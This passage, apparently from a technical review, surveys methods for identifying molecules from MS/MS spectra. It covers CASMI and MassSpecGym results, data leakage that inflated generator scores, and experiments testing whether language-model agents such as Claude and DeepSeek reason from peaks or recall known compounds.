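The 2017 figure comes from Friedrich Schiller University Jena's *CASMI 2017 results are out*. That year's contest data lacked isotope patterns, and SIRIUS often chose the wrong formula, which in several cases excluded the right structure from the search.

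Wrong formulas were a much smaller problem in 2022. According to Fiehn Lab's *CASMI 2022 results*, Kai Dührkop, one of CSI:FingerID's developers, submitted 222 answers in the main round, of which 208 had the right formula but only 57 had the right structure. Choosing among isomers was therefore the harder step, unless the searched databases lacked many of the compounds. Two other teams each got 58 structures right out of 228. One entrant got 38% right but submitted only 55 structures.

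The 2015 paper that introduced CSI:FingerID reported an earlier comparison that also searched PubChem. Ruttkies and colleagues quote its results as 39% for CSI:FingerID, 12% for CFM-ID (a program that predicts whole spectra from structures), and 9% for the original MetFrag.

Recent reviews still rely on some of these older kinds of test. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance*, a 2026 review, reports that SIRIUS found 76% of formulas and CSI:FingerID about 62% of structures for compounds from actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria. The figures come from the UmetaFlow workflow, in which SIRIUS had to predict the formulas itself. The review does not name the structure database. The result is well above the CASMI scores, but compounds from a well-studied group of bacteria may be easier to identify than the mixed set used in a contest. Current versions of CSI:FingerID may also do better than those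 in the table because the developers have had more spectra to train them on.

### Molecules unlike the training data

A common objection to CSI:FingerID is that its models work less well on molecules that were not in their training data. *An end-to-end deep learning framework for translating mass spectra...*, which presents a competing method, calls the drop significant.

The developers tested this in 2016. During the contest, they noticed that many of their first-ranked structures were also in their training data. When they later removed all the contest compounds from that data and retrained the program, the number of correct answers fell from 70 to 36. The weedkiller pendimethalin fell from first place to 569th.

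They first reply that the program still learns something general. With 36 correct answers on the positive-ion spectra, it still did better than any individual program that did not use the CSI approach, the best of which, MS-FINDER, had 32. Schymanski and colleagues also looked at the 44 positive-ion spectra whose compounds were in no team's training data. The retrained CSI:FingerID was right for 13 and MetFrag for one. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that CSI:FingerID only memorises spectra.

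The second reply concerns how to test such programs. In the parody, Hoffmann and colleagues argue that no test structure should appear in the training data, even as its mirror image or in a spectrum from another laboratory. Their result of 49.6% meets this standard. It comes from the same 127 positive-ion spectra as the 28% in 2016, although PubChem is the larger database. The later test supplied the formula and used a newer version of the program, so the results cannot show how much of the gain came from better training.

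This standard still allows close relatives of a test compound into the training data. The developers consider that acceptable because a small change to a molecule can greatly alter how it breaks apart, so a model would struggle to succeed by memorising. Their argument addresses memorising, but a program could still do badly on a family of molecules that is almost absent from the training data.

The developers' research group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena warns on its news page that nobody should expect a model trained on a small part of the "universe of biomolecules" to work for all of it. The group also estimates that the amount of MS/MS training data takes a decade or two to double, and most new reference spectra come from compounds that other libraries already contain.

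The group has tried to make up for this with the huge number of unidentified spectra in public collections. Pretraining the models on these spectra improved the identification rate by only about one percentage point. The group then obtained funding for self-training, in which a model learns from some of its own predictions.

MetFrag's bond-breaking doesn't depend on training spectra, apart from the few used to set its three exponents, but its low scores show that this alone is not much of an advantage. For an unusual molecule, a chemist could run both programs and look more closely at the candidates that both rank highly. In 2016, a combination of six programs ranked 82 structures first, more than any of the six did alone.

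### Licences and access

SIRIUS is partly open source. Friedrich Schiller University Jena's *Terms of use* (2021) place the desktop and command-line programs under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. These programs can calculate formulas and fragmentation trees on an ordinary computer. Böcker Lab, the group behind SIRIUS, describes CSI:FingerID and COSMIC as proprietary services that run on a remote server. Since version 5, users have needed an account and a licence for them, according to the lab's *Account and license*.

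The university offers the services free for academic work. Its 2021 terms exclude for-profit use, consulting and joint projects with funding from non-academic institutions. Companies must buy a licence from Bright Giant, whose *About us* page describes it as the only provider for non-academic users. The terms also let the university withdraw access from anyone who sends an unusually large number of queries, so a laboratory should ask the university first if it wants an automated system to submit thousands of spectra.

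It is less clear whether a company may redistribute the open part. The AGPL permits commercial redistribution, but the notice in Böcker Lab's code repository prohibits it for the group's methods "in whole or in part". A company would need to clarify this before including SIRIUS in a product.

MetFrag is available under the GNU Lesser General Public License, version 2.1 or later, with no extra restrictions on non-academic users. A laboratory can also run it on its own computers with a local file of candidate structures, which makes it suitable for confidential samples.

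## Models that generate structures directly from a spectrum

CSI:FingerID and MetFrag can only rank structures from a list of candidates. Hoffmann and colleagues could add computer-generated bile acids to their list only because they knew what kind of molecule to expect. In de novo generation, a model proposes a structure directly from the spectrum, without a list, so it could in principle identify a molecule that is in no library or database.

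Asher and colleagues call generating a structure directly from a spectrum the most challenging form of structure identification. A candidate list makes the task easier because it excludes nearly all the wrong answers. On MassSpecGym, the benchmark that most of these models use, a random pick from lists of isomers is right about 3% of the time, while a program that assembles random, chemically valid molecules with the right formula scores 0%. A generator also has to place every bond correctly, even when the fragments don't distinguish between possible structures, as with caffeine and isocaffeine.

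### The MassSpecGym benchmark

Bushuiev and colleagues released MassSpecGym in 2024 because research groups had been testing their models on different data, some of it proprietary. It contains 231,000 spectra of 29,000 molecules. About two thirds of the molecules come from public libraries, and the team measured the rest. They removed noisy spectra, including those in which plausible fragment formulas explained less than half of the total intensity. All the remaining spectra come from [M+H]+ or [M+Na]+ ions, so the benchmark does not test models on negative-ion data.

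It sets three tasks:

- In generation, the model receives a spectrum and proposes up to ten structures.
- In retrieval, it ranks up to 256 candidates that have the right mass.
- In spectrum simulation, it receives a structure and the instrument settings and predicts the spectrum. The score is the cosine similarity to the measured one.

Generation and retrieval also have an easier version in which the model receives the correct formula. Most published comparisons use that version, and the scores below are also from that version unless noted otherwise.

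The benchmark's most important feature is how it separates training molecules from test molecules. Earlier benchmarks usually removed only exact duplicates, so a model could train on theobromine and face caffeine in the test. Bushuiev and colleagues instead measured how many bonds separate two molecules:

distance = bonds in A + bonds in B − 2 × bonds in the largest structure they share

Not counting bonds to hydrogen, caffeine has 15 bonds and theobromine has 14, all of which also occur in caffeine. The distance between them is therefore 15 + 14 − 2 × 14 = 1. The team grouped the molecules so that any two on different sides of the split are at least 10 apart, so if caffeine is in the test set, theobromine and theophylline must be there too.

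In 2024, every model the team tried scored 0% in generation, even when given the molecule's chemical formula. Two of them were transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, and wrote molecules as text. The best model in retrieval, MIST, scored 9.6%. The best program in simulation reached an average cosine similarity of 0.52.

The best corrected scores in two 2026 papers are about 10% for generation and 40% for retrieval. *MS-GPT* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model with the best generation score, also called MS-GPT. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark's first year, tested a retrained MIST, which had the best retrieval score. GLACIER, a newer simulation program, does almost as well at retrieval, with 39.5%. It predicts a spectrum for every candidate and ranks the candidates by how well their predicted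 spectra fit the measured one. These retrieval scores are not comparable with the CASMI results, because the right structure is ranked against at most 255 other candidates.

### How an encoder turns peaks into a fingerprint

FRIGID and MS-GPT, two current generators, work in two stages. An encoder predicts a molecular fingerprint from the spectrum, as CSI:FingerID does, and a decoder then generates structures that fit the fingerprint and the formula.

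Both models use MIST as the encoder. *De Novo Molecular Generation from Mass Spectra via Many-Body Enhanced Diffusion* (2026) presents another generator built on MIST and describes how the encoder works. Software first assigns the most probable formula to each peak. In the caffeine spectrum, the peak at m/z 138.0659 is represented by the formula C6H8N3O+ and the peak's intensity. The network then compares the peaks in pairs, using the difference between their formulas. For the peaks at m/z 138 and 110, that difference is CO, the piece that broke off. Finally, the network averages the results over all the peaks to produce the fingerprint.

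The fingerprint has 4,096 positions. Each stands for one or more arrangements of an atom and its neighbours up to two bonds away. MIST gives a probability for each position.

Predicting a fingerprint first helps make up for a shortage of training data. MassSpecGym has spectra for only 29,000 molecules, but a computer can calculate the fingerprint of any known structure, so the decoder can train on hundreds of millions of molecules that have no measured spectra. The drawback is that the decoder trains on exact fingerprints but then has to work with MIST's predictions, which contain errors.

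### How FRIGID and MS-GPT write the structure

FRIGID's decoder is a diffusion language model. According to the 2026 paper *FRIGID*, it starts from a mostly blank line of text that represents a molecule and gradually fills in the blanks. A simulation program then predicts how the finished molecule would break apart. FRIGID blanks out the parts of the molecule whose predicted fragments don't match the spectrum and fills them in again.

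If FRIGID proposed enprofylline for the caffeine spectrum, the simulator should predict a fragment that the spectrum lacks. FRIGID would then rewrite the part of the molecule responsible for that fragment. In Liu and colleagues' corrected results, ten rounds of this process raised Top-1 accuracy from 8.2% to 9.1% and Top-10 accuracy from 9.8% to 12.2%.

MS-GPT writes each molecule in a single pass, one piece of text at a time, and interprets MIST's probabilities more carefully than most generators, which count every feature above a single cutoff as present. With the invented caffeine probabilities from the CSI:FingerID example, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps the methyl group on a nitrogen atom (0.95) and the carbonyl group (0.90). A cutoff of 0.15 also keeps the hydrogen atom on a nitrogen atom (0.20), which caffeine doesn't have. The decoder might then write a different molecule with the same formula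 as caffeine, such as theophylline with an ethyl group in place of one methyl group.

Nobody can know the best cutoff for an unidentified spectrum, so MS-GPT uses 20 cutoffs. Zhao and colleagues chose a range that produces fingerprints with about 36 to 53 features on average, because the molecules in MassSpecGym's training data average about 42. The decoder generates five molecules for each fingerprint, or 100 in total. MS-GPT merges duplicates and puts structures with the right formula first, starting with those it generated most often. If fewer than ten have the right formula, it edits atoms and bonds in some of the others to reach ten.

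A last training step gets the decoder used to MIST's errors. The team froze the decoder's main weights and trained a small add-on with predicted fingerprints in place of perfect ones. These changes had the following effects on MassSpecGym:

| Version of MS-GPT | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, no add-on | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| 20 cutoffs, no add-on | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| 20 cutoffs and the add-on | 10.2% | 13.2% |

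MS-GPT takes about three seconds per spectrum to generate 100 molecules on one graphics card. Generating 1,000 takes about 21 seconds and raises Top-10 accuracy to 15.1%, but Top-1 accuracy only to 10.8%. An agent can also call either generator as a tool and evaluate the candidates itself.

About 35% of MS-GPT's first choices are either correct or closely resemble the true structure. An incorrect but similar structure can still be useful to a chemist, because it may be enough to recognise the chemical family.

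Most of the failures start with the encoder. When MIST's fingerprint was poor, MS-GPT almost never found the exact structure. Even a perfect fingerprint isn't always enough. One test molecule was a ring-shaped peptide, and a second peptide had the same amino acids in a different order. Their fingerprints were identical because both peptides contain the same groups of atoms within two bonds of any central atom. MS-GPT ranked the wrong peptide first no matter how many molecules it generated.

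All these scores apply only when the chemist already knows the formula. When Zhao and colleagues used a program to predict the formula from the spectrum, its top prediction was right for only 39.5% of spectra, and MS-GPT's Top-1 accuracy fell to 5.4%. Dividing the 100 attempts among the five most likely formulas raised the accuracy to 6.8%. The benchmark's spectra don't include an isotope pattern, so a laboratory that has a good one should get the formula right more often.

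### DreaMS and unlabelled spectra

MIST learns from spectra of known molecules, but most recorded spectra are unidentified. DreaMS, from the Prague group that leads MassSpecGym, learns from these unidentified spectra. The group collected 24 million distinct, good-quality spectra from a public repository, hid some of the peaks in each one, and trained the model to predict them. The model also had to predict which of two compounds would leave the chromatography column first. The answers to both tasks are already in the data, so nobody has to identify the molecules.

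DreaMS turns a spectrum into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar molecules, rather than generating a structure. Chemists can use the embedding to search a library for the same compound or a close relative, even when few peaks line up and a cosine score would be low. With further training on identified spectra, DreaMS can also predict properties such as whether a molecule contains fluorine, which is useful because fluorine has only one stable isotope and so can't be detected from the isotope pattern.

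DreaMS can identify a molecule from a list only when paired with a model that turns structures into embeddings too. Liu and colleagues combined it with ChemBERTa, which reads molecules as text, and the pair ranked the right structure first for 82.4% of MassSpecGym's test spectra. The result was spurious because the pair had learned to pick the candidate whose text format differed from the rest. A molecule can have several correct text forms. Caffeine, for example, can be written as CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C or Cn1c(=O)c2c(ncn2C)n(C)c1=O. In MassSpecGym, the right answers kept the format of the library they came from, while software had rewritten all the wrong candidates in a standard format. The pair's score fell to 6.7% once all the candidates had the same format.

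A program that used only the format, without any spectra, scored 99.7%. Taking the first candidate in PubChem's default order was right 50% of the time, for much the same reason that literature counts did so well in the CASMI contest. Version 1.5 of MassSpecGym fixes the format but not the bias towards well-known molecules.

### Why the best score fell from 23.9% to 10.2%

In August 2026, the best published Top-1 accuracy for generation on MassSpecGym was 23.9%, according to Asher and colleagues. That figure came from the first version of the MS-GPT paper. The current version gives 10.2%, mainly because of a different encoder.

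Because few molecules have measured spectra, developers often also train MIST on simulated ones. FRIGID's developers used simulated spectra for 457,818 PubChem molecules, which they had selected for their resemblance to the test molecules. They removed the test molecules themselves, but MIST could still be trained on their close relatives, which MassSpecGym's split is meant to prevent. MS-GPT used the same encoder.

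Asher and colleagues measured how close these relatives were for 100 test molecules. They used Tanimoto similarity, which divides the number of features two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. The median similarity to the nearest training molecule was 0.90 for well-documented compounds and 0.82 for obscure ones.

Liu and colleagues trained a replacement on simulated spectra of 4 million molecules that nobody had selected for their resemblance to the test set. The scores changed as follows:

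| Generator | Earlier Top-1 | Corrected Top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| MolForge with MIST | 31.8% | 3.3% |
| MS-GPT | 23.9% | 10.2% |
| FRIGID | 18.3% | 9.1% |

Zhao and colleagues also ran the current MS-GPT with the old encoder and got 24.8%, so the encoder accounts for nearly all the difference.

MolForge, an older decoder, had used another version of MIST with a separate fault. The software processed spectra in batches and padded the shorter ones with dummy peaks that it failed to ignore. The score was 31.8% in batches of 24 but 10.7% when the same spectra were processed one at a time. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce that MIST encoder from its published recipe, and its predictions looked to them like the result of leakage.

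They found problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported MassSpecGym results. Papers still cite the old numbers. For example, *GEMS* (2026), an October paper on a method that searches among isomers, lists FRIGID at 18.29% in its comparison table.

### What stricter splits do to the scores

A decoder's training data can contain close relatives of the test molecules too. Liu and colleagues trained the same decoder on several sets of molecules, each with more of these relatives removed than the last, and used the corrected encoder every time. The table gives Top-1 accuracy for their smallest and largest sets.

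| Decoder's training molecules | 2.5 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| All test molecules included | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Exact test molecules removed | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Similarity of 0.8 or more also removed | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| Similarity of 0.7 or more also removed | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| Similarity of 0.6 or more also removed | 6.0% | 8.9% |

The strictest rule reduced the number of correct answers by about a quarter with the small set and about 7% with the large set. It removed 0.9% of the small set's molecules and less than 0.1% of the large set's. Relatives made up a larger share of the small set because it came largely from databases of drugs, natural products and human metabolites.

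Including the test molecules in the decoder's training data hardly helped. This suggests that the decoder seldom fails because a structure is new to it, and it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the fingerprint is the weak point.

In individual cases, the result can still depend on similar molecules in the decoder's training data. In one case, MIST's predicted fingerprint had a similarity of only 0.61 to the true one, yet the decoder generated the correct molecule. The decoder's training data contained a molecule with a similarity of 0.98 to the correct one. The two differed in a single feature, which MIST had predicted correctly.

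MS-GPT scored 8.5% when Zhao and colleagues trained it from scratch on 50 million molecules, none with a similarity of 0.7 or more to a test molecule. The drop from 10.2% isn't due only to the stricter rule, because the training set was also half the size. The main model also had the advantage of starting from an existing decoder, and Asher and colleagues point out that nobody had removed the test molecules from that decoder's training data.

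Even the corrected encoder doesn't meet the benchmark's own standard for separating training molecules from test molecules. Its 4 million extra molecules only had to be more than two bonds away from every test molecule, whereas the split for measured spectra requires ten. MIST's retrieval score is 40.3% with the simulated spectra and 9.6% without them. Liu and colleagues' encoder comparisons all used the two-bond limit, so they don't show how much of that gain depends on molecules that closely resemble the test molecules. The corrected generation scores could fall again under a stricter limit.

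A split also does not stay valid indefinitely. *Critical Mass* (2026) argues that splits of this kind drift as the spectral libraries change. In MassSpecGym, for example, a newly measured molecule might be within ten bonds of both a training molecule and a test molecule. The organisers would then have to leave it out or move a whole group of molecules across the split, and scores from before and after the move would not be comparable.

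## Two experiments on language models with and without tools

In November 2026, Asher and colleagues at Matterworks gave a language model several tools, including generators such as MS-GPT, and measured how much each contributed to the model's accuracy. Earlier studies of agents for MS/MS had at most compared a full set of tools with none, which can't show which tool matters. Crucible, a benchmark from the same month, tested 14 other language models on chemistry tasks that include identifying molecules from MS/MS spectra.

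### The NMR result that prompted the Matterworks study

In June 2026, Kamber reported in *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* that Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's language model, could work out molecular structures from NMR data without tools. He gave it 15 problems, each with an exact mass and lists of the hydrogen and carbon signals. For each of the seven most complex molecules, he also provided the structure of its starting material. Claude tried each problem three times and could propose up to three structures per attempt.

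Claude found all eight simpler structures on every attempt. Of the other seven, it found four every time and the other three on two of three attempts, so it succeeded in 42 of 45 attempts. Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) explains that the compounds came from preprints posted after the model's training cutoff, so Claude is unlikely to have memorised them.

The starting material was a large hint because a reaction usually leaves much of a molecule unchanged. Anthropic reports that without it, Claude could repeat the same reasoning on the most complex molecules and never settle on an answer.

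NMR data is also better suited to this kind of reasoning. Each signal depends mainly on an atom's immediate surroundings, so a chemist can work out a molecule piece by piece. Caffeine's eight carbon atoms give eight signals, but its MS/MS spectrum in the earlier example had only four peaks, and isocaffeine could account for all of them. In MS/MS, fragments can also rearrange as they form, and their proportions change with the adduct and the instrument. Asher and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether the NMR result would hold for MS/MS.

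### How the study separated recall from reasoning

A language model can name the right molecule by working out the structure from the peaks, or by recalling a compound from its training data that fits the formula and a few masses. To distinguish between these, Asher and colleagues chose 100 compounds from MassSpecGym's test set. Half were well documented, with at least 100 linked records in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The other half had none and were named only by a systematic chemical name.

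The team picked the 50 undocumented compounds at random, then paired each with the documented compound whose spectrum was most similar in precursor m/z and number of peaks. The adduct matched in 48 of the 50 pairs and the instrument type in 41. The team did not match collision energy, which had a median of 45 electronvolts for the documented compounds and 30 for the undocumented ones. They excluded spectra with three or fewer fragment peaks.

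This even split gives famous compounds far more weight than they have in MassSpecGym, where only 9% of the test molecules have 100 or more PubMed records and 43% have none. The study did not cover the rest, which fall in between. Its averages over all 100 compounds are therefore not comparable with ordinary MassSpecGym scores.

Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one in the NMR test, received the peaks, the precursor m/z, the correct molecular formula and the instrument settings. It had no spectral library, candidate list or internet access and could not run code. It had to return five ranked structures, and the scoring ignored the arrangement of atoms in space.

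Claude's instructions were to rank structures by how well they explained the fragments, not by how familiar they were. In the runs with tools, it also had to write down its own candidates before calling any tool, because seeing a list of plausible structures could change its judgement.

The team then added three kinds of tools one at a time:

- Subformula annotation lists the formulas that each peak could have, given the formula of the whole molecule.
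- Forward prediction uses GLACIER to simulate the spectrum of a structure that Claude proposes.
- De novo generation used FRIGID, MS-GPT or LSM-GEN (Matterworks' own generator) in separate runs.

### What each tool added

The table gives Top-1 accuracy. Each generator run also had the other two tools.

| Tools available to Claude | Documented compounds | Undocumented compounds | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
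| None | 52% | 2% | 27% |
| Subformula annotation | 62% | 2% | 32% |
| Forward prediction added | 56% | 2% | 29% |
| FRIGID added | 68% | 12% | 40% |
| MS-GPT added | 86% | 26% | 56% |
| LSM-GEN added | 80% | 38% | 59% |

Without tools, Claude identified 26 of the 50 documented compounds and one of the 50 undocumented ones. Subformula annotation raised the documented count to 31, and adding forward prediction then lowered it to 28. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Neither tool helped with the undocumented compounds.

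Both tools only check structures that the model proposes. If the model never proposes the right structure, correct peak labels and simulated spectra can only show that its proposals are wrong. Generators propose structures themselves, and only they raised accuracy on the undocumented compounds. The gains with MS-GPT and LSM-GEN are statistically significant, but FRIGID's gain of five compounds is not significant on its own.

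### Why the results point to recall

Given caffeine's spectrum and the formula C8H10N4O2, Claude could answer "caffeine" without using the peaks, because the formula appears next to that name in many documents. The same guess would be wrong for isocaffeine, which has the same formula, even though its spectrum might be just as clear. A model that reasons from the peaks should do about equally well on documented and undocumented compounds with similar spectra, but Claude's accuracy differed by 50 percentage points between the two groups.

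The undocumented spectra did contain usable information, since MS-GPT alone identified 18% of these compounds and LSM-GEN alone identified 32% from the same peaks and formulas. Claude's wrong answers for these compounds were seldom close. The average Tanimoto similarity of its first choices to the true structures was 0.31 for undocumented compounds and 0.66 for documented ones.

Asher and colleagues found another sign that Claude was relying on recall. The PubChem pages for 31 of the 100 compounds show the five tallest peaks of an MS/MS spectrum as text, which Claude may have read during training. Claude identified 61% of those compounds and 12% of the others. If the 31 compounds had easier spectra, the generators should have done better on them too. But FRIGID and LSM-GEN scored about the same on both groups, and MS-GPT did slightly worse on the 31.

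The percentages also imply that the one undocumented compound Claude identified was among those 31, because it got 19 of the 31 right and only 18 of those were documented. So even that success may not have come from the peaks alone.

Claude still identified 32% of the documented compounds whose PubChem pages show no spectrum, so the peak lists there can't explain all of its correct identifications. It probably relied on the formula and on what it had read about the compound in those cases.

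Claude reached its 64,000-token limit for reasoning on 54% of the undocumented spectra and 32% of the documented ones, and the software then prompted it to answer from its reasoning so far. A higher limit might have helped a little. But even for the 23 undocumented compounds where Claude settled on an answer without being prompted, at most one answer was right.

The generators' accuracy also fell by a factor of two to four on undocumented compounds, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than their coverage in the literature. Documented compounds had closer relatives in the generators' training data, because chemists make many variants of well-known drugs and natural products. Claude's accuracy fell by a factor of 26, so even if the undocumented compounds were somewhat harder for every method, that would explain only a small part of its drop.

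### How well the agent chose among candidates

With a generator, Claude mainly had to choose from the candidates the generator listed. The next table compares the generator's first choice with the agent's. "In the list" is the share of spectra for which the generator's candidates included the right structure.

| Generator and compounds | Generator's first choice right | Right structure in the list | Agent's first choice right |
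|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGID, documented | 24% | 30% | 68% |
| MS-GPT, documented | 48% | 58% | 86% |
| LSM-GEN, documented | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| FRIGID, undocumented | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| MS-GPT, undocumented | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| LSM-GEN, undocumented | 32% | 40% | 38% |

The agent identified documented compounds correctly more often than the candidate list included the right structure, so it must have added structures of its own. With MS-GPT as the generator, 15 of the agent's 43 correct answers were structures that MS-GPT had not proposed. Most of these probably came from the language model's memory, as most of its correct answers did without tools.

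Memory was little help with the undocumented compounds, so in practice the agent could identify one only if the generator's list included the right structure. When it did, the agent ranked that structure first 67% to 95% of the time, depending on the generator. Asher and colleagues take this as evidence of reasoning, since Claude could hardly have remembered compounds that appear in no paper. For example, it could compare each candidate with the measured fragments and discard any that didn't fit.

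The evidence for that skill is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Of the 50 undocumented compounds, the agent got only three or four more right than each generator did alone. The largest gain was with MS-GPT, from 9 correct to 13. Even if the agent kept all nine correct answers and added four, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight. The agent did better with all three generators, which is encouraging, but all three tests used the same compounds.

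Better ranking could not have raised the scores much. Across all the runs, the agent had the right structure but failed to rank it first in at most 14% of the errors. In nearly all the other errors, neither Claude nor its tools had proposed the right structure.

### What the agent costs

The agent with MS-GPT cost up to $1.15 per spectrum, and MS-GPT alone cost about $0.04. Allowing for accuracy, each correct answer cost roughly twenty times as much with the agent, $2.05 against $0.11. The extra cost per additional correct answer is a better guide to whether the agent is worth using:

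(1.15 − 0.04) ÷ (0.56 − 0.33) ≈ $4.80

With LSM-GEN, which makes fewer mistakes for the agent to correct, the figure is about $9. That is cheap if a laboratory urgently needs to identify a compound. But for a sample with 5,000 spectra, the agent would cost nearly $6,000, while the generator alone would cost less than $200.

Generators made the agent more accurate and slightly cheaper. Without one, Claude used most of its tokens listing and rejecting structures from memory, and each spectrum cost $1.27. With a generator, it usually answered after three tool calls. Asher and colleagues suggest identifying most spectra by library matching and database search, using the generator alone for most of the rest, and saving the agent for the few that matter most.

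### Limitations and the authors' interest

All the authors are employees and shareholders of Matterworks, which developed LSM-GEN and has not disclosed its architecture. Their conclusion that progress depends on better specialist tools favors Matterworks, because it makes one. But the most important result, 52% against 2%, involves no Matterworks tool, and the public generators show the same pattern as LSM-GEN. Other researchers could repeat those parts of the study.

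A more serious problem is that the encoders of all three generators were trained on the same simulated spectra that inflated the earlier MassSpecGym scores of MS-GPT and FRIGID. The generators' results in the Matterworks study are therefore probably too high, both alone and with the agent. Claude's 2% without tools is unaffected, so the gap between it and the generators may be smaller than reported.

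Asher and colleagues also acknowledge that PubMed records only approximate what a model has read. Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data, and every compound in the study has a PubChem page, so Claude may have seen some of the "undocumented" ones. They tested only Opus 5, with one set of settings, and note that it is not the strongest model on every scientific task.

Earlier tests of language models without tools gave even lower scores. Asher and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which four models were given MassSpecGym spectra and told to reason step by step. None of them ever included the right structure among its ten answers. The models were older or smaller than Opus 5, so the study could not show whether a frontier model would also fail.

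### MS/MS tasks in the Crucible benchmark

In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,078 tasks from across chemical research, such as planning a synthesis, calculating an energy or identifying a compound. The agents could use 75 chemistry tools. A program checked each final answer against a published reference or a set of requirements, because a tool can run without error and still produce a chemically wrong result.

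In one group of 150 tasks, the agent has to identify a molecule's structure. Sixty of these tasks use MS/MS spectra from MassSpecGym, and the other 90 use mainly NMR data. In the MS/MS tasks, the agent receives the peaks, precursor m/z, adduct, collision energy and molecular formula. It can make up to 30 tool calls and submit three structures, but only the first counts.

The tools can label peaks, calculate masses, look up a compound by name and score how well a proposed structure explains the fragments. The agent can also write and run Python code. It has no spectral library, search for structures by formula or de novo generator, so it has to propose the candidates itself. Claude was in much the same position in the Matterworks study before the team added a generator.

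The table gives each model's accuracy on the 150 structure tasks, followed by its score out of 100 on the whole benchmark with and without tools.

| Model | Structure tasks, with tools | Whole benchmark, with tools | Whole benchmark, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7% | 52.7 | 22.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.3% | 54.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.0% | 54.0 | 21.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 54.0% | 50.9 | 19.5 |
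| GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.0% | 53.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 50.0% | 46.9 | 22.0 |
| Ling-3.0-Flash | 47.3% | 38.0 | 18.3 |
| Hy3-295B-A21B | 46.7% | 45.8 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 41.3% | 45.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.7% | 40.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 33.3% | 38.9 | 19.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 33.3% | 40.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 27.3% | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 22.7% | 30.2 | 14.8 |

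The paper gives no separate score for the 60 MS/MS tasks, so these figures can't show how well any model reads MS/MS spectra. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 88 of the 150 structure tasks, and in principle all 88 could have been among the 90 that don't come from MassSpecGym. The Matterworks results make a low MS/MS score plausible for obscure compounds, but Crucible doesn't sort its compounds by how well known they are.

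Tools raised the models' scores on the whole benchmark two- to threefold. That average covers tasks from synthesis planning to molecular simulation, so it is weak evidence of how much tools help with MS/MS in particular.

In the part of the benchmark that covers structures and other measurements, agents' most common mistake was giving a molecule with the right formula but the wrong arrangement of atoms. Agents also ignored their own checks. In one structure task, a tool showed that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's preferred candidate had the wrong formula, but the agent still ranked it first and put a candidate with the right formula second.

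### How DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified a relative of a known drug

Liu, Li and colleagues describe only one MS/MS case in detail, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in it. The spectrum had ten peaks, the tallest at m/z 149.0710. The precursor was an [M+H]+ ion at m/z 600.2929, and the formula was C32H37N7O5. The model made 18 tool calls before submitting its answer.

The model first ran tools that analysed the unknown molecule's formula and labelled the tallest peak as C8H9N2O+. Neither result suggested a structure, but the model linked the molecule's formula to dabigatran etexilate, an anticoagulant drug whose formula it gave from memory as C34H41N7O5. A name lookup confirmed the drug's formula, which differs from the unknown molecule's by C2H4.

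Dabigatran etexilate has an ethyl ester at one end and a six-carbon chain, part of a carbamate group, at the other. Replacing the ethyl ester with a free acid removes C2H4, so the model proposed the resulting structure. A tool confirmed that the proposal had the right formula and an exact mass of 599.2856.

The formula did not determine where the C2H4 was missing. It could also be missing from the other end, which would leave the ethyl ester intact and shorten the six-carbon chain to four. The model first compared four candidate isomers with different chains, but this did not help because the scoring tool matched all of them to the same seven peaks.

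The model then used Python to calculate what the molecule had lost to produce the peak at m/z 434.2205:

600.2929 − 434.2205 = 166.0724

This is close to the mass of C8H10N2O2 (166.0742). That formula matches the side chain at the ester end, with a free acid in place of the ester. With the ethyl ester still attached, the same piece would be C10H14N2O2 (194.1055). The loss therefore places the missing C2H4 at that end.

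The tallest peak could not have distinguished the acid side chain from the ester version, because both would give the same ion at m/z 149.0709, the acid after losing water and the ester after losing ethanol.

The scoring tool scored the wrong answer slightly higher, giving 0.9068 to the isomer with the shorter chain and 0.8916 to the free acid. The model found that the isomer could produce the peaks at m/z 434 and 452 only through unusual shifts of hydrogen atoms, and it correctly ranked the free acid first.

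| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| The idea of dabigatran etexilate | Memory |
| Formulas, exact masses and peak labels | Tools |
| The proposal to replace the ester with an acid | Knowledge of the drug's structure, and a formula difference checked with a tool |
| The loss of 166.0724 | Tool |
| The link between that loss and the acid side chain | The model's reasoning |
| The final choice against the tool's score | The model's reasoning |

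The model interpreted the spectrum well here, but it relied on prior knowledge of dabigatran etexilate and used the peaks to choose between a few variants of the drug. The run gives no evidence that it could have assembled a molecule with 32 carbon atoms from ten peaks without that knowledge. One published success also can't show how often this approach works.

### Why Gemini alone probably scored under 4%

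Neither experiment tested Gemini, so any explanation of its score is an inference. 杨 concludes from Google's result that the models cannot reliably work out a structure from a peak list alone. The two experiments suggest a more specific explanation, that Gemini had no good source of candidate structures.

Google's test compounds are made-to-order chemicals, so they probably resemble the undocumented half of the Matterworks set. Without tools, Claude identified 2% of the compounds in that half, and Gemini was right in under 4% of its attempts on Google's compounds. Even without skills, Gemini would probably have scored much higher if Google had tested famous drugs and metabolites instead.

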